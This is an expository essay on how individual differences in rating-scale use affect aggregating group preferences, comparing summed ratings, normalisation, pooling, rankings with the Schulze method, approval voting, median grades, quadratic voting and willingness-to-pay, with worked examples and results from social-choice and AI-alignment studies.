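The mean and spread of a person's ratings are poor estimates of how that person generally uses the scale when they have rated only about six statements. The mean of six independent ratings typically differs from the person's true mean by about 0.4 times their true standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a standard deviation calculated from six of them will be between about 0.4 and 1.6 times the true value in 95% of cases.

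Two people with identical habits and unrelated opinions would therefore often have different calculated standard deviations. In about 15% of such pairs, one would be more than twice the other. The estimates by Benjamin and colleagues imply that real differences in stretch are this large slightly less often, so a correction based on six ratings could introduce as much distortion as it removes.

The problem is worst for people who hardly vary their answers. Someone who rates all six statements 4 has no range to divide by, and a designer can leave those ratings alone because they favour no statement. But if that person answers 5 once by mistake, the 0–1 scale gives that statement 1 and the others 0, so the mistake counts as much as another person's gap between 1 and 7.

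Hierarchical models reduce this problem by combining information from many people. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, developed one for surveys such as those on customer satisfaction, with separate location and scale effects for each respondent. These effects correspond to the shift and the stretch. A hierarchical model assumes that everybody's effects come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the whole sample. It then moves each person's own estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the person has supplied less data. In the simplest case,

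estimate = w × (person's own figure) + (1 − w) × (average figure),

w = variance between people / (variance between people + variance of the error).

The variation in stretch that Benjamin and colleagues found, and their typical error with 18 calibration questions, make w about 0.54. If someone's apparent stretch were 1.6, their estimated stretch would be 1.32. With only six questions, the variance of the error would be about three times as large, which would lower w to 0.28 and the estimate to 1.17.

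Pooling can also change which statement wins. Suppose the average person's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. On G and H alone, the first person's standard deviation is 3 and the others' is 0.5. Full normalisation uses these figures unchanged and picks H. With w at 0.28, the pooled estimates are 1.92 and 1.22, and G wins by 3.1 to 1.6. H wins only if w is more than two thirds, which would be far too much weight to give an estimate based on two ratings.

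Ratings from a group of five aren't enough to establish the common distribution, so a designer would need ratings from earlier participants. Even then, pooling deals only with random error and doesn't show whether someone's mild ratings reflect mild opinions or a habit of avoiding strong answers.

### Normalising before or after prediction

A system that predicts people's preferences can normalise at two stages, and the order matters. One option is to normalise the reward model's scores for each member. Subtracting a member's average score removes the arbitrary constant that pairwise training leaves behind. Dividing by the standard deviation stops members with predictable opinions from having wider gaps between their scores, but it also gives full weight to preferences the model can barely predict.

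Suppose the model gives a 60% probability that Joan prefers statement A to statement C, 60% that Karl does, and 90% that Lena prefers C to A. If we then normalise each person's predicted scores to a 0–1 scale, A wins by two to one, even though the expected number of people who prefer C is higher (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.7, against 1.3 for A).

The other option is to normalise the ratings of the people in the training data and train the model to predict those. With two statements, everybody's normalised ratings are 1 and 0, so the model would predict 0.6 for A and 0.4 for C for both Joan and Karl, and 0.1 for A and 0.9 for C for Lena. The predicted totals are 1.3 for A and 1.7 for C, which match the expected numbers of supporters. The scale still depends on which statements the training participants rated, so a designer would want everyone to rate a large and similar set of statements.

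## When do differences in scale use change which statement wins?

Every correction for scale use can introduce errors of its own, so a designer needs to know how often uncorrected ratings pick the wrong statement. We can write the earlier model of scale use in a shorter form, in which person i's rating is

aᵢ + bᵢ·uᵢ.

Here uᵢ is how strongly the person favours the statement, in units that we can compare between people. The constant aᵢ contains the shift, and bᵢ is the stretch. Let gᵢ be the person's true gap, or how much more they favour statement x than statement y. The gap between the two totals is then

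Σ (aᵢ + bᵢ·uᵢ(x)) − Σ (aᵢ + bᵢ·uᵢ(y)) = Σ bᵢ·gᵢ.

The shifts cancel because everybody rates both statements, but each person's true gap between the statements counts in proportion to their stretch. Positive stretches can change which statement wins only when people disagree about which they prefer, because a statement that everybody prefers wins whatever the stretches are.

### Five people and five hundred

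Suppose five people have true gaps of 2, 2, −1, −1 and −1. The total is 1, so the first statement should win. Let their stretches vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is close to what Benjamin and colleagues measured. The total is still 1 on average, but its standard deviation is

0.3 × √(2² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.

By a normal approximation, the total falls below zero and the wrong statement wins about 16% of the time.

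With 500 people in the same proportions, the true total is 100 and the standard deviation is about 10. For the wrong statement to win, the total would have to fall ten standard deviations below its average, which is practically impossible. Even with 50 people, the chance is below 0.1%. The lead grows in proportion to the number of people, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

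Differences in scale use are less likely to change the winner for Joan, Karl and Lena than for the five people. If we take their ratings as their true views and then stretch each person's at random, A keeps the highest sum unless Lena's stretch exceeds Joan's and Karl's combined, which has about a 3% chance of happening.

In a small group, random error produces the wrong winner more often than stretch does. If we add the error that Benjamin and colleagues measured, about one point on a seven-point scale, to every rating, the chance of the wrong winner among the five people rises from 16% to about 38%. With 500 people, the chance is still only about one in 800.

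Larger groups don't help the Rawlsian minimum in the same way. Suppose everybody's true rating of one statement is 4, while another statement is a 3 for one person and a 5 for everyone else. The first statement should win under the minimum. If people's shifts vary independently with a standard deviation of half a point, the second wins in about 21% of groups of five and 83% of groups of 500. A larger group is more likely to include somebody whose very low shift lowers the first statement's minimum rating.

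### When one side stretches more

If each of the three opponents has a stretch of 1.5 and the two supporters stay at 1, the total becomes 2 + 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the wrong statement wins. With 500 people in the same proportions, the total is −50, so enlarging the group widens the margin without correcting the error.

The average gap in a large group shows why:

average of b·g = (average b) × (average g) + covariance of b and g.

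If stretch is unrelated to opinion, the covariance is zero and the sum ranks the statements correctly. If opponents stretch more than supporters, the covariance is negative, and it doesn't shrink as the group grows. In the example, the winner changes once the opponents' average stretch is more than a third higher than the supporters'. That threshold corresponds to a correlation of about −0.45 between stretch and gap if stretches still average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

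A much smaller difference in scale use can change the winner of a close contest. Frequent churchgoers, for example, had a stretch about 0.2 lower than people who never attend. Suppose the two groups prefer different statements equally strongly and have stretches of 0.9 and 1.1. The churchgoers' statement then loses unless they make up more than 55% of the raters. If they make up 52%, their statement should win because they are the majority, but the other statement gets the higher sum however many people take part.

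Stretches can also be correlated within communities without being related to opinion. Suppose our 500 people belong to five communities of 100, and everyone in a community has the same gap and the same stretch. We are then averaging over only five independent stretches, so the chance of the wrong winner is back to 16%.

The ratings themselves don't show whether opponents stretch more or simply feel more strongly, just as Lena's mild answers about traffic fitted both explanations.

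### Pivato's general result

The mathematician Marcus Pivato has proved a general version of the claim that independent differences average out. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, multiplies each person's utility by an unknown factor cᵢ that converts it into units we can compare between people. The factor is roughly the inverse of a stretch, so someone who stretches by 1.5 needs a factor of two thirds. The planner ignores the factors and adds up what people report. Pivato assumes the following:

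- The factors are independent of each other, average 1 and have a variance of at most σ_c².
- The reports may contain random errors, which average zero, are independent between people and unrelated to the factors, and have a variance of at most σ_ε².
- For every option, the average squared utility across people is below some limit M².

For any tolerance δ and probability p, the option with the highest reported total is then within δ of the best possible average utility, with a probability of at least 1 − p, if the number of people is at least

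8 × (M²·σ_c² + σ_ε²) / (p·δ²).

In Pivato's example, M is 5, the factors have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 5. We need 600,000 people to be 99% sure of coming within 0.2 of the best average utility, where utilities range from −9 to 9.

That number is so high because the guarantee covers any distribution of factors and errors within those limits, however lopsided. In our example with gaps of 2 and −1, suppose the factors have a standard deviation of 0.3, there is no random error, and each person's two ratings are equally far on either side of "neutral". By the formula, we need about 1,000 people to be 99% sure of coming within 0.2 points per person of the best, but by the normal approximation, 30 are enough to give the right statement a 99% chance of winning.

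Pivato (2016), in *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules*, replaces the 8 in the formula with four times the number of options. That is still 8 for two options, but it is 64 for 16 candidates, the number in the system by Bakker and colleagues, so choosing among them takes eight times as many people.

The most important condition for agreement ratings is that all the factors have the same average. Pivato explains in a footnote that setting this average to 1 loses no generality, because we can first rescale the utilities of anyone whose factor has a different average. But to do this, a planner must know whom to rescale and by how much. If opponents of a statement typically stretch their ratings by 1.5 and the planner doesn't know it, the opponents' factors average about two thirds, and the guarantee no longer applies.

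The result is also a new argument for normalisation. Pivato applies it to ratings on the 0–1 scale, where the unknown factor is how much each person has at stake between their worst and best options. A large group can find the option with the highest true total even though stakes differ, as long as the stakes are unrelated to opinions. This condition fails if people who drive for a living have more at stake in speed limits and mostly want the same statement, and adding more people doesn't fix that.

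Pivato acknowledges that data on voting suggest the independence assumptions are false, because people in the same community may share opinions, strengths of preference and errors. He made the assumptions to keep the exposition simple and reports that the results extend to correlated voters if the correlations aren't too strong. This extension covers communities whose members resemble each other, but a systematic difference between supporters and opponents is a separate problem.

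Strategic exaggeration can create differences in scale use that change which statement wins. Pivato cites a result that, in a large election with scores from 0 to 1, each voter's best strategy is to give every option either 0 or 1. If campaigners on one side do this and everyone else answers honestly, how much people stretch their scores depends on their opinion.

### When would rankings pick the same winner?

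Positive stretch never changes which of two statements a person rates higher, so it can't change the result of a majority vote between them, even when stretch is correlated with opinion. But a majority vote leaves out the true size of each person's preference. Among the five people, three prefer the second statement, so it wins the vote even though the first has the higher true total. The result is the same with 500 people in those proportions.

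| True gaps | Stretch | Winner by sum of ratings | Winner by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, −1, −1, −1 | Independent, standard deviation 0.3 | Wrong in 16% of groups | Always wrong |
| 2, 2, −1, −1, −1 | 1.5 for opponents, 1 for supporters | Always wrong | Always wrong |
| 1 for 52% of people, −1 for 48% | 0.9 for supporters, 1.1 for opponents | Always wrong | Always right |

Pivato observes that a majority picks the statement with the higher true total exactly when the average gap and the median gap have the same sign. In the first two rows the signs differ, since the average is 0.2 and the median is −1. The signs must agree if the average gap is larger than the standard deviation of the gaps, which is about 1.5 here. In a large group, they are also very likely to agree if people's utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution in which no two options have the same average. It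 is therefore plausible that the signs agree when strong feelings are spread evenly over both sides, but they differ when an intense minority faces a mild majority.

With more than two options, we can also award points for each place in a person's ranking. Pivato shows that a large population can find the best option this way if the points for each place match the average utility of the options ranked there. With three options and a symmetric distribution of utilities, the correct points are equally spaced, which is the Borda rule. With seven options and utilities that follow a bell curve, the points are 1, 0.56, 0.26, 0, −0.26, −0.56 and −1, so the steps are wider at the ends than in the middle. The proof assumes that people with one ranking don't systematically have stronger preferences than people with another. The first row's gaps of 2 against −1 violate this assumption.

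### Can ratings help if scale use is arbitrary?

Pivato's result requires limits on how much people's use of the scale varies, but a computer science theorem about a different task allows almost any variation. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, consider reviewers who score items such as conference papers. Each item has one true value, and each reviewer turns values into scores with their own unknown function, which can have any shape as long as better items get higher scores. Wang and Shah prove that these scores can still be more useful than the rankings they imply, contrary to what many researchers believed.

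In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, and chance decides who gets which. Nobody has compared the items, so rankings are useless and a method based on them can only guess. Wang and Shah first prove that no fixed rule, such as choosing the item with the higher score, beats guessing in every case. They then propose choosing the higher-scoring item with probability

[1 + w(d)] / 2,

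where d is the gap between the scores and w is a function that rises with the gap but stays below 1, such as d/(1 + d). This randomised method has a better than even chance of being right, whatever the reviewers' functions are.

For example, suppose two items are worth 0.8 and 0.3, and a different reviewer scores each one. One reviewer reports the true value and the other adds 1. If the generous reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3, so the worse item scores higher. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3. If both assignments are equally likely, always choosing the higher score is right half the time. The randomised method is right with a probability of one third in the first case, where the gap is 0.5, and 0.8 in the second, where the gap is 1.5. On average, it is right 57% of the time.

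The method works because the better item gets the higher score under at least one of the two ways of assigning the reviewers. If it scores higher under only one, its lead there is larger than its deficit under the other.

Wang and Shah extend this to larger panels. If half the reviewers score one item and half score the other, then comparing means or medians is not guaranteed to beat guessing, however many reviewers there are. One reviewer with a large enough bias can decide which mean is higher. Wang and Shah instead pair up the scores, apply the randomised method to each pair and take a majority vote. They also show that if each reviewer scores a random pair of items from a longer list, and every true ranking is equally likely, a randomised method that uses the scores is more likely to recover the whole ranking than any method that uses only the reviewers' rankings.

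In a simulation of the two-reviewer case, the randomised method cut the error rate from 50% to about 45% when one reviewer was biased. But when both reviewers reported true values, its error rate was still about 38%, while choosing the higher score would have made no errors.

The theorem doesn't justify adding agreement ratings. It assumes that each item has one true value, but members of a group really disagree about how good a statement is. It also assumes that items are assigned to raters at random, but in our groups everybody rates every candidate. Without random assignment, two people's scores for two different items are consistent with either item being better, so no method is guaranteed to beat a guess. Finally, the rating functions must give different scores to different values, but people have to fit many degrees of agreement into seven answers.

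Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a program chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who reported that normalising reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful". They suggest that each reviewer may give too few scores to estimate a correction. This is also a problem for someone who has rated six statements.

### Testing this on real ratings

The direct test is to take a large set of real ratings and see whether the winner changes when we treat scale use differently. Researchers don't seem to have published this comparison for statements that a group has to choose between, but the data exist. The study of the Habermas Machine, a later DeepMind system that also drafts statements for groups, collected both ratings and rankings of the same statements.

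For each group, a researcher could find the winner by the sum of the raw ratings, by the sum after normalisation and by the rankings. Disagreement between ratings and rankings wouldn't by itself show that scale use had distorted the sum, since the five people's true views already produce different winners. Three further checks would help to find the cause:

- Multiply each person's ratings by random stretches with a standard deviation of 0.3, many times over, and count how often the winner changes. This measures how close the contests are.
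- Measure how widely each person spreads their ratings on other questions, and test whether this predicts which statement they favour here. If it does, one side may be stretching more.
- Check how often a person ranks two statements in the opposite order to their own ratings. This gives an idea of the random error.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers many more countries than the first dataset, with 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. In 8,011 conversations, participants wrote to language models about subjects of their choice. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. Kirk and colleagues chose scores over rankings partly because researchers can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse, though they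 acknowledge that scores are less comparable between people.

These scores can test whether the best-rated model changes under different treatments. Shifts don't cancel here, because people rate different models and some models may happen to get more generous raters. The effect should be small if each person is randomly assigned models from the 21. About 1,000 people would then rate each model, and shifts of the size that Benjamin and colleagues measured would move its average by about a quarter of a point out of 100. Differences between countries are harder to interpret. If people in one country spread their scores more widely, they may use the slider differently, or they may have asked questions that separate good models from bad ones.

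The survey that participants completed before the conversations is closer to our problem. They all rated the same statements about how important various qualities are in a language model, using a slider from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree" that recorded a number from 0 to 100. The leading statements, about factuality, fluency and helpfulness, had average ratings within three points of each other, between 86 and 89, with standard deviations between 14 and 16.

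If people's ratings of two such qualities are unrelated, the gaps between each person's two ratings have a standard deviation of about 21 points. Stretches unrelated to those gaps would change the average gap among 1,500 people by only about 0.2 points. But a one-point lead would disappear if the correlation between stretch and gap were about −0.16, and a three-point lead would disappear if it were about −0.48. If the two ratings tend to rise and fall together, the gaps vary less, so it would take a stronger negative correlation to erase the same leads.

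Kirk and colleagues linked each rating to the participant's country, age, education and religion, so a researcher could look for such correlations among people who rated identical statements. But the average ratings are so close to the top of the slider that many people can't spread their ratings further upwards, and the straight-line model fits them badly. The participants all answered in English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated, so the sample may understate how much scale use varies between cultures.

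## Would rankings, approvals, medians or trade-offs work better?

A system can avoid most problems of scale use by keeping only the order of each person's ratings. The Habermas Machine, built by much of the same DeepMind team as the 2022 system, does this with predicted ratings. Like the 2022 system, it drafts candidate statements and predicts how each member of a group would score them. It then turns each member's scores into a ranking and holds a simulated election in which every ranking has equal weight. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 participants in the UK, usually in groups of five.

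Shifting or stretching a person's scores doesn't change their order, and neither do a reward model's arbitrary constants, so none of these affect a rule that uses only rankings. Tessler and colleagues give other reasons for their election rule. Similar drafts don't split the vote, and strategic voters can't easily manipulate the result.

Like normalising the predicted scores, however, ranking them gives full weight to preferences that the model can barely predict.

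### How the Schulze method finds a winner

The election uses the Schulze method. According to *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018), the Debian project and the Wikimedia Foundation have adopted it for internal votes. The method starts by counting, for each pair of statements, how many people rank one above the other. A statement that beats every other one wins. For Joan, Karl and Lena, A wins because it beats both B and C by two to one.

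The Schulze method is more useful when the majorities form a cycle, as they did for the ten people who rated X, Y and Z. Seven preferred Y to X, seven preferred Z to Y, and six preferred X to Z. It looks for chains of wins that lead from one statement to another, and a chain is as strong as its narrowest win.

| Pair | Strongest chain for the first | Strongest chain for the second |
|---|---|---|
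| Z and X | Z beats Y, Y beats X: 7 | X beats Z: 6 |
| Z and Y | Z beats Y: 7 | Y beats X, X beats Z: 6 |
| Y and X | Y beats X: 7 | X beats Z, Z beats Y: 6 |

Z wins because its chain against each rival is stronger than that rival's chain against it. When three statements form a cycle, this gives the same result as dropping the weakest defeat, and Electowiki's *Schulze method* settles a similar example that way.

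Similar options can split the vote when people name only one favourite. Suppose five of nine people would be happy with either of two almost identical drafts, and four want a third. If the five divide three to two, the third draft wins with four votes. The Schulze method uses rankings to compare drafts in pairs, so both similar drafts beat the third by five to four. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) traces the requirement that similar options not split the vote to T. N. Tideman in 1987, and reports that Schulze proved his method meets it.

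The guarantee covers only drafts that everybody ranks next to each other. If one member puts another statement between two similar drafts, they no longer count as clones. The guarantee also doesn't settle which of the similar drafts should win. In *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) find that most of the well-known rules that pass the clone test fail a stricter one.

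Voters can still gain by voting strategically under a method that resists it. Three of the ten people rank Y first, X second and Z last, so Z's victory is their worst result. If all three put X first instead, X beats both Y and Z by six to four and wins.

### What a ranking can't express

With only two statements, the Schulze method is a majority vote, so it picks H over G even when two people rate H one point higher and one person rates G six points higher. With more statements, if a majority ranks the same few above all the others, the method always picks one of those few, however strongly everyone else objects.

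Tessler and colleagues found that minorities did influence the results. They used a language model to place each opinion and group statement on a line between the two sides of a question. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first round of statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after participants wrote critiques. Written critiques let people explain how much something matters to them, which a ranking can't do. But the weights are averages over many groups, and a particular group could still get a statement that overrides its minority.

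Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. That comparison tests the whole system, including the drafting, so it doesn't show whether rankings were a better choice than ratings.

### How much welfare can rankings lose?

Computer scientists measure the loss with a ratio called distortion:

distortion = highest average utility of any option / average utility of the chosen option,

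taken in the worst case over all utilities that fit the rankings. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best option.

The answer depends on how we restrict the utilities. Suppose that just over half of a large group prefers H to G, so H wins a majority vote:

| Restriction on each person's utilities | Worst case for H | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | The majority gets almost nothing from either; the minority gets 1 from G and 0 from H | No limit |
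| They sum to one | The majority gets about ½ from each; the minority gets 1 from G and 0 from H | About 3 |
| Lowest is 0, highest is 1 | Everybody gets 1 from their favourite and 0 from the other | 1 |

In the last row, rankings appear to lose nothing because the normalisation has already removed every difference in intensity, so a low distortion is reassuring only if you accept the normalisation.

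With three or more options, the theory gives stranger results. Suppose that 50 people rank A first, 50 rank B first, one ranks C first, and the other 100 all rank C second. C beats both A and B by 51 to 50 in head-to-head votes. If people's utilities are 1 for their favourite and 0 for the rest, C's total is 1 and A's is 50. This ratio grows without limit as the two groups of 50 get larger.

This is why every rule that always elects a statement that beats all the others, such as the Schulze method, has infinite distortion in the classic theory (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025, *Distortion of AI Alignment*). Among rules that don't use chance, the best by this standard is to count only first choices, but Gölz and colleagues regard such prescriptions as unnatural. In the worst case, a second choice is worth nothing to the person who ranked it there. If second place instead means "I could live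 with this", a group looking for common ground might well want C.

Gölz and colleagues get more moderate results by assuming that people's choices are noisy. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows the Bradley–Terry model, preferring x to y with probability

σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))),

where a higher β means less noise. At β = 5, people choose an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99% of the time, but they choose an option worth 0.1 over one worth 0 only 62% of the time. How often an option wins therefore says something about how much people care.

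It doesn't say enough, because the curve flattens. Suppose that 20% of people value one option at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value that option at 0 and all others at 0.1. At β = 5 the minority's option wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so it looks no better than the rest. Its average utility is 0.2, though, against 0.08 for the others. Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

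(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5.

The theory also applies to methods that train language models on people's preferences. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons, which amounts to the Borda rule. Its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 at β = 5. Another method, Nash learning, chooses a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats more than half the time, and it has the best possible guarantee on distortion.

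In practice, the trained model has to stay close to the original, which widens the gap. The standard method's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning's guarantee still holds.

These guarantees assume that everyone has the same β, meaning that the same difference in utility makes everyone's choices equally predictable. This is close to Edgeworth's proposal to compare people by their just-noticeable differences. The guarantees also don't cover the Habermas Machine's election, because it uses a fixed ranking for each member, which omits the noise that carries information about intensity.

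### Approvals and median grades

Approval voting requires less information than a ranking. Each person says which statements they could accept, and the statement with the most approvals wins. An approval shows only that a person's rating reaches some threshold, and the choice of threshold can change the winner. If Joan, Karl and Lena approve everything they rate "neutral" or higher, C wins with three approvals. If they approve only what they rate "somewhat agree" or higher, A and B tie with two each. If they approve only what they rate "strongly agree", A wins.

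When people are asked only "Could you accept this as the group's statement?", each person sets their own threshold for saying yes. An easy-going person approves more statements than a strict one with the same views, so a difference in thresholds acts much like a shift in ratings. Someone who approves everything has no influence on the result.

Majority judgment keeps more of the scale. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki propose that people grade each option in words such as "good" or "poor", and that the option with the highest median grade wins. If the number of grades is even, they use the lower of the two middle grades as the median. If two options have the same median, they remove one median grade from each and compare the new medians, repeating this until the medians differ.

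Medians need no assumption about the size of the steps between ratings. Statement D (7, 7, 3, 3) had a higher mean than E (5, 5, 5, 4) with equal steps and a lower one with the altered steps. If we take the lower of the two middle ratings as the median, D's is 3 and E's is 5, so E ranks higher under every spacing that keeps the ratings in order. F (7, 7, 5, 4) also has a median of 5. Removing one 5 from both E and F breaks the tie and puts F ahead of E, because F's median rises to 7 while E's stays at 5.

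Medians do need each grade to mean the same level of agreement for everyone, because the middle grade depends on whether one person's "agree" ranks above another's "neutral". In the following example, five people rate statements P and Q. In the first row, they all use the scale the same way. In the second, the last two people spread the same views twice as widely around "neutral". In the third, only the third person changes, rating both statements one point lower.

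| Scale use | P | Q | Sum | Median | Approvals (5 or more) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | 6, 6, 5, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | P, 23–22 | P, 5–4 | P, 3–2 | P, 3–2 |
| Stretch | 6, 6, 5, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 6, 6 | Q, 24–21 | P, 5–4 | P, 3–2 | P, 3–2 |
| Shift | 6, 6, 4, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 3, 5, 5 | P, 22–21 | Q, after a 4–4 tie | Tie, 2–2 | P, 3–2 |

The stretch changes the winner by sum but not by median or approvals, since nobody's answer crosses from one side of "neutral" to the other. The shift doesn't change the winner by sum, but it makes Q the winner by median and produces a tie in approvals. Replacing the sum with the median or a count of approvals therefore removes the sensitivity to the stretch but introduces sensitivity to the shift. Only the majority vote picks P every time.

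Choosing by median can also go against what most of the group prefers. Suppose three people rate one statement 1, 5 and 6, and another 2, 4 and 7, respectively. Two of the three prefer the second, which also has the higher sum, but the first wins because its median is 5 and the other's is 4.

### Who gains by exaggerating?

The examples so far assume that people answer honestly and differ only in how they use the scale. But adding ratings also gives people a reason to misreport. If Lena changes her rating of C from 4 to 7, the total for C rises from 12 to 15 and ties with A. Joan and Karl can respond by lowering their own ratings of C from 4 to 1. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) point out in *Who cares?* that respondents give up nothing by exaggerating like this on an ordinary rating scale.

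If everybody answers only 1 or 7, each 7 adds six points more than a 1, so the sum becomes a count of approvals and the ratings no longer show how strongly people feel. If only most people answer this way, anyone who honestly answers 3 or 5 has less influence than they do.

The alternatives change what a dishonest answer can achieve:

- **Median:** Exaggeration works only if it carries an answer across the middle. When Lena raises C to 7, its median stays at 4. In the first row of the table above, the two people who prefer Q could rate P 1 and Q 7, and P would still win.
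- **Approval:** Nobody can approve a statement more than once, but people can move their threshold. If Joan and Karl approve A and B, Lena can break the tie by approving B, which she dislikes slightly less than A.
- **Ranking:** There is no gap to widen, so a dishonest voter has to change the order, as the three supporters of Y did. This usually requires some knowledge of how others will vote.

In the Habermas Machine's simulated election, writing a more forceful opinion helps a participant only if it changes the order of their predicted scores.

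### Paying for strong opinions with votes

Quadratic voting requires people to spend more credits to give stronger answers. Each person has a budget of credits to spend on votes for or against proposals. One vote on a proposal takes 1 credit, two take 4, three take 9, and v votes take v². If every vote took the same number of credits, a person would do best to spend them all on the proposal they care about most. Because each further vote on a proposal takes more credits than the last, a person does better to spread their credits across proposals.

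Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, compared quadratic voting with a seven-point scale. They randomly assigned registered voters in the United States to one of three surveys on ten policies, including abortion, the minimum wage and equal pay. 1,095 people rated the policies, 1,048 spread 100 credits over them, and another 1,055 did both, one after the other.

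People took longer over quadratic voting than over ratings (132 seconds against 102) and revised their answers more often (five times on average against once). Among those who used both methods, 13.1% gave the strongest possible rating to at least eight policies, but only 7.2% bought three or more votes on that many. The budget forces some of this restraint, because four votes on each of seven policies would cost 112 credits.

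To find out whether the extra effort revealed anything, Quarfoot and colleagues asked people which issues they wanted information about so that they could take action. Those who bought more votes for a policy were more likely to ask, but the top rating did not separate them from those who bought fewer. However, ticking a box for information is a mild form of action. The researchers also noticed that surprisingly few people cast zero votes on a policy, perhaps because they spent leftover credits on policies they had no opinion on.

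Cavaillé and colleagues used stronger tests, with 3,551 people from a representative US panel. One group gave ratings, a second also rated how important each issue was to them, and a third used quadratic voting. Participants then decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize to donate to groups campaigning on gun control or immigration. Four months later, some could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

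The predicted difference in behaviour between people who gave the lowest and highest answers was larger under quadratic voting than under ordinary ratings. This gap between the methods was clear for donations but less precisely estimated for the later tasks. Adding a question about importance helped less consistently. Quadratic votes also matched people's interests more closely. Groups of respondents who cast more votes for equal pay included a larger share of women.

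The slopes are steeper partly because quadratic voting leaves only a few very committed people at the ends of its scale. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that the signal and the noise increased by about the same proportion. More people also dropped out of the quadratic survey (6% against 1%).

### Does everyone's credit buy the same amount of caring?

Cavaillé and colleagues ask whether two people who each spend nine credits on a proposal care about it equally. The mathematics of the budget shows what we would have to assume. Let wⱼ be how much a person cares about proposal j, and suppose that each vote on it is worth wⱼ to them. They get the most from 100 credits by buying

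vⱼ = 10 × wⱼ / √(w₁² + w₂² + …).

Suppose each person has 100 credits to spend across two proposals, and buying n votes on a proposal uses n² credits. If Mark's preferences on the two proposals have strengths 3 and 4, he buys 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, which uses 36 + 64 = 100 credits. Someone who cares twice as much about both buys the same votes. If Nina has only a mild opinion on the first proposal and none on the second, she buys 10 votes on the first and outvotes Mark on that proposal.

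Equal budgets therefore normalise people's opinions, much as dividing by the standard deviation does, except that the formula measures strength from "no opinion" instead of from the person's average. The method sets everyone's total strength of feeling to the same amount. It can show that Mark cares more about the second proposal than the first, and having to spend his budget on votes discourages him from pretending otherwise. *I can show what I really like* likewise recommends quadratic voting for learning people's relative preferences when resources are limited.

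A group that votes only on drafts about one question would face the problems of normalising over a short list. The Habermas Machine's groups discussed three questions in a session, so each member could have had one budget of credits to spend across all three. Someone who drives for a living could then have saved credits for the question about the speed limit, but would have had less say on the other two.

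### Willingness to pay

In the original proposal for quadratic voting, people could buy votes with real money. Quarfoot and colleagues used artificial credits, partly so that differences in income wouldn't affect the votes. Others see money as the natural unit for strength of preference, because £5 is five times £1 in a way that a rating of 5 isn't five times a rating of 1.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make this case for training language models. Suppose one model avoids a dangerous medical error on one question and another writes slightly better answers to two questions. Counting wins favours the second model. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only such comparisons can always find the preferred model, since two people can make identical comparisons and still weigh the questions differently. They also argue that how consistently people choose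 an answer doesn't show how much the difference matters to them, because people choose an answer without a spelling mistake about as reliably as one without dangerous advice.

Researchers asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took about 6–10% longer than asking which response was better. In one experiment, the researchers trained on either the amounts or the simple comparisons, then checked whether the result favoured whichever of two models the same person preferred overall. It did in 90% of 401 cases after training on the amounts, compared with 83% after training on the comparisons.

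When trained as full language models, the two versions matched people's preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). The version trained on amounts did better when each case was weighted by its stated value (56.7% to 52.8%). As intended, it concentrated on the cases for which people said they would pay more, but it did worse on matters of style.

Nobody actually paid, so people could exaggerate as easily as they can with ratings. Real payments would discourage exaggeration, but they would also give people with more money an advantage. Suppose Joan and Karl would each pay £10 to have A instead of C, and Lena would pay £12 to have C instead of A. A wins by £20 to £12. If Lena is poorer and each pound matters twice as much to her, her £12 counts for as much as £24 from either of them, and C should win. Robbins said no observation could settle this kind of comparison between rich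 and poor.

Whitfill and Slocum assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person, and they divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. They justify this by noting that multiplying all the values by a constant doesn't change which model is best. That is true for a single set of preferences, and they say explicitly that they are optimising the developer's preferences, not combining a group's. In a group, dividing each person's amounts by a different number can change which option wins, and the result is no longer in pounds. The designer would have to defend either counting a pound the same for everyone or giving everyone's amounts the same spread.
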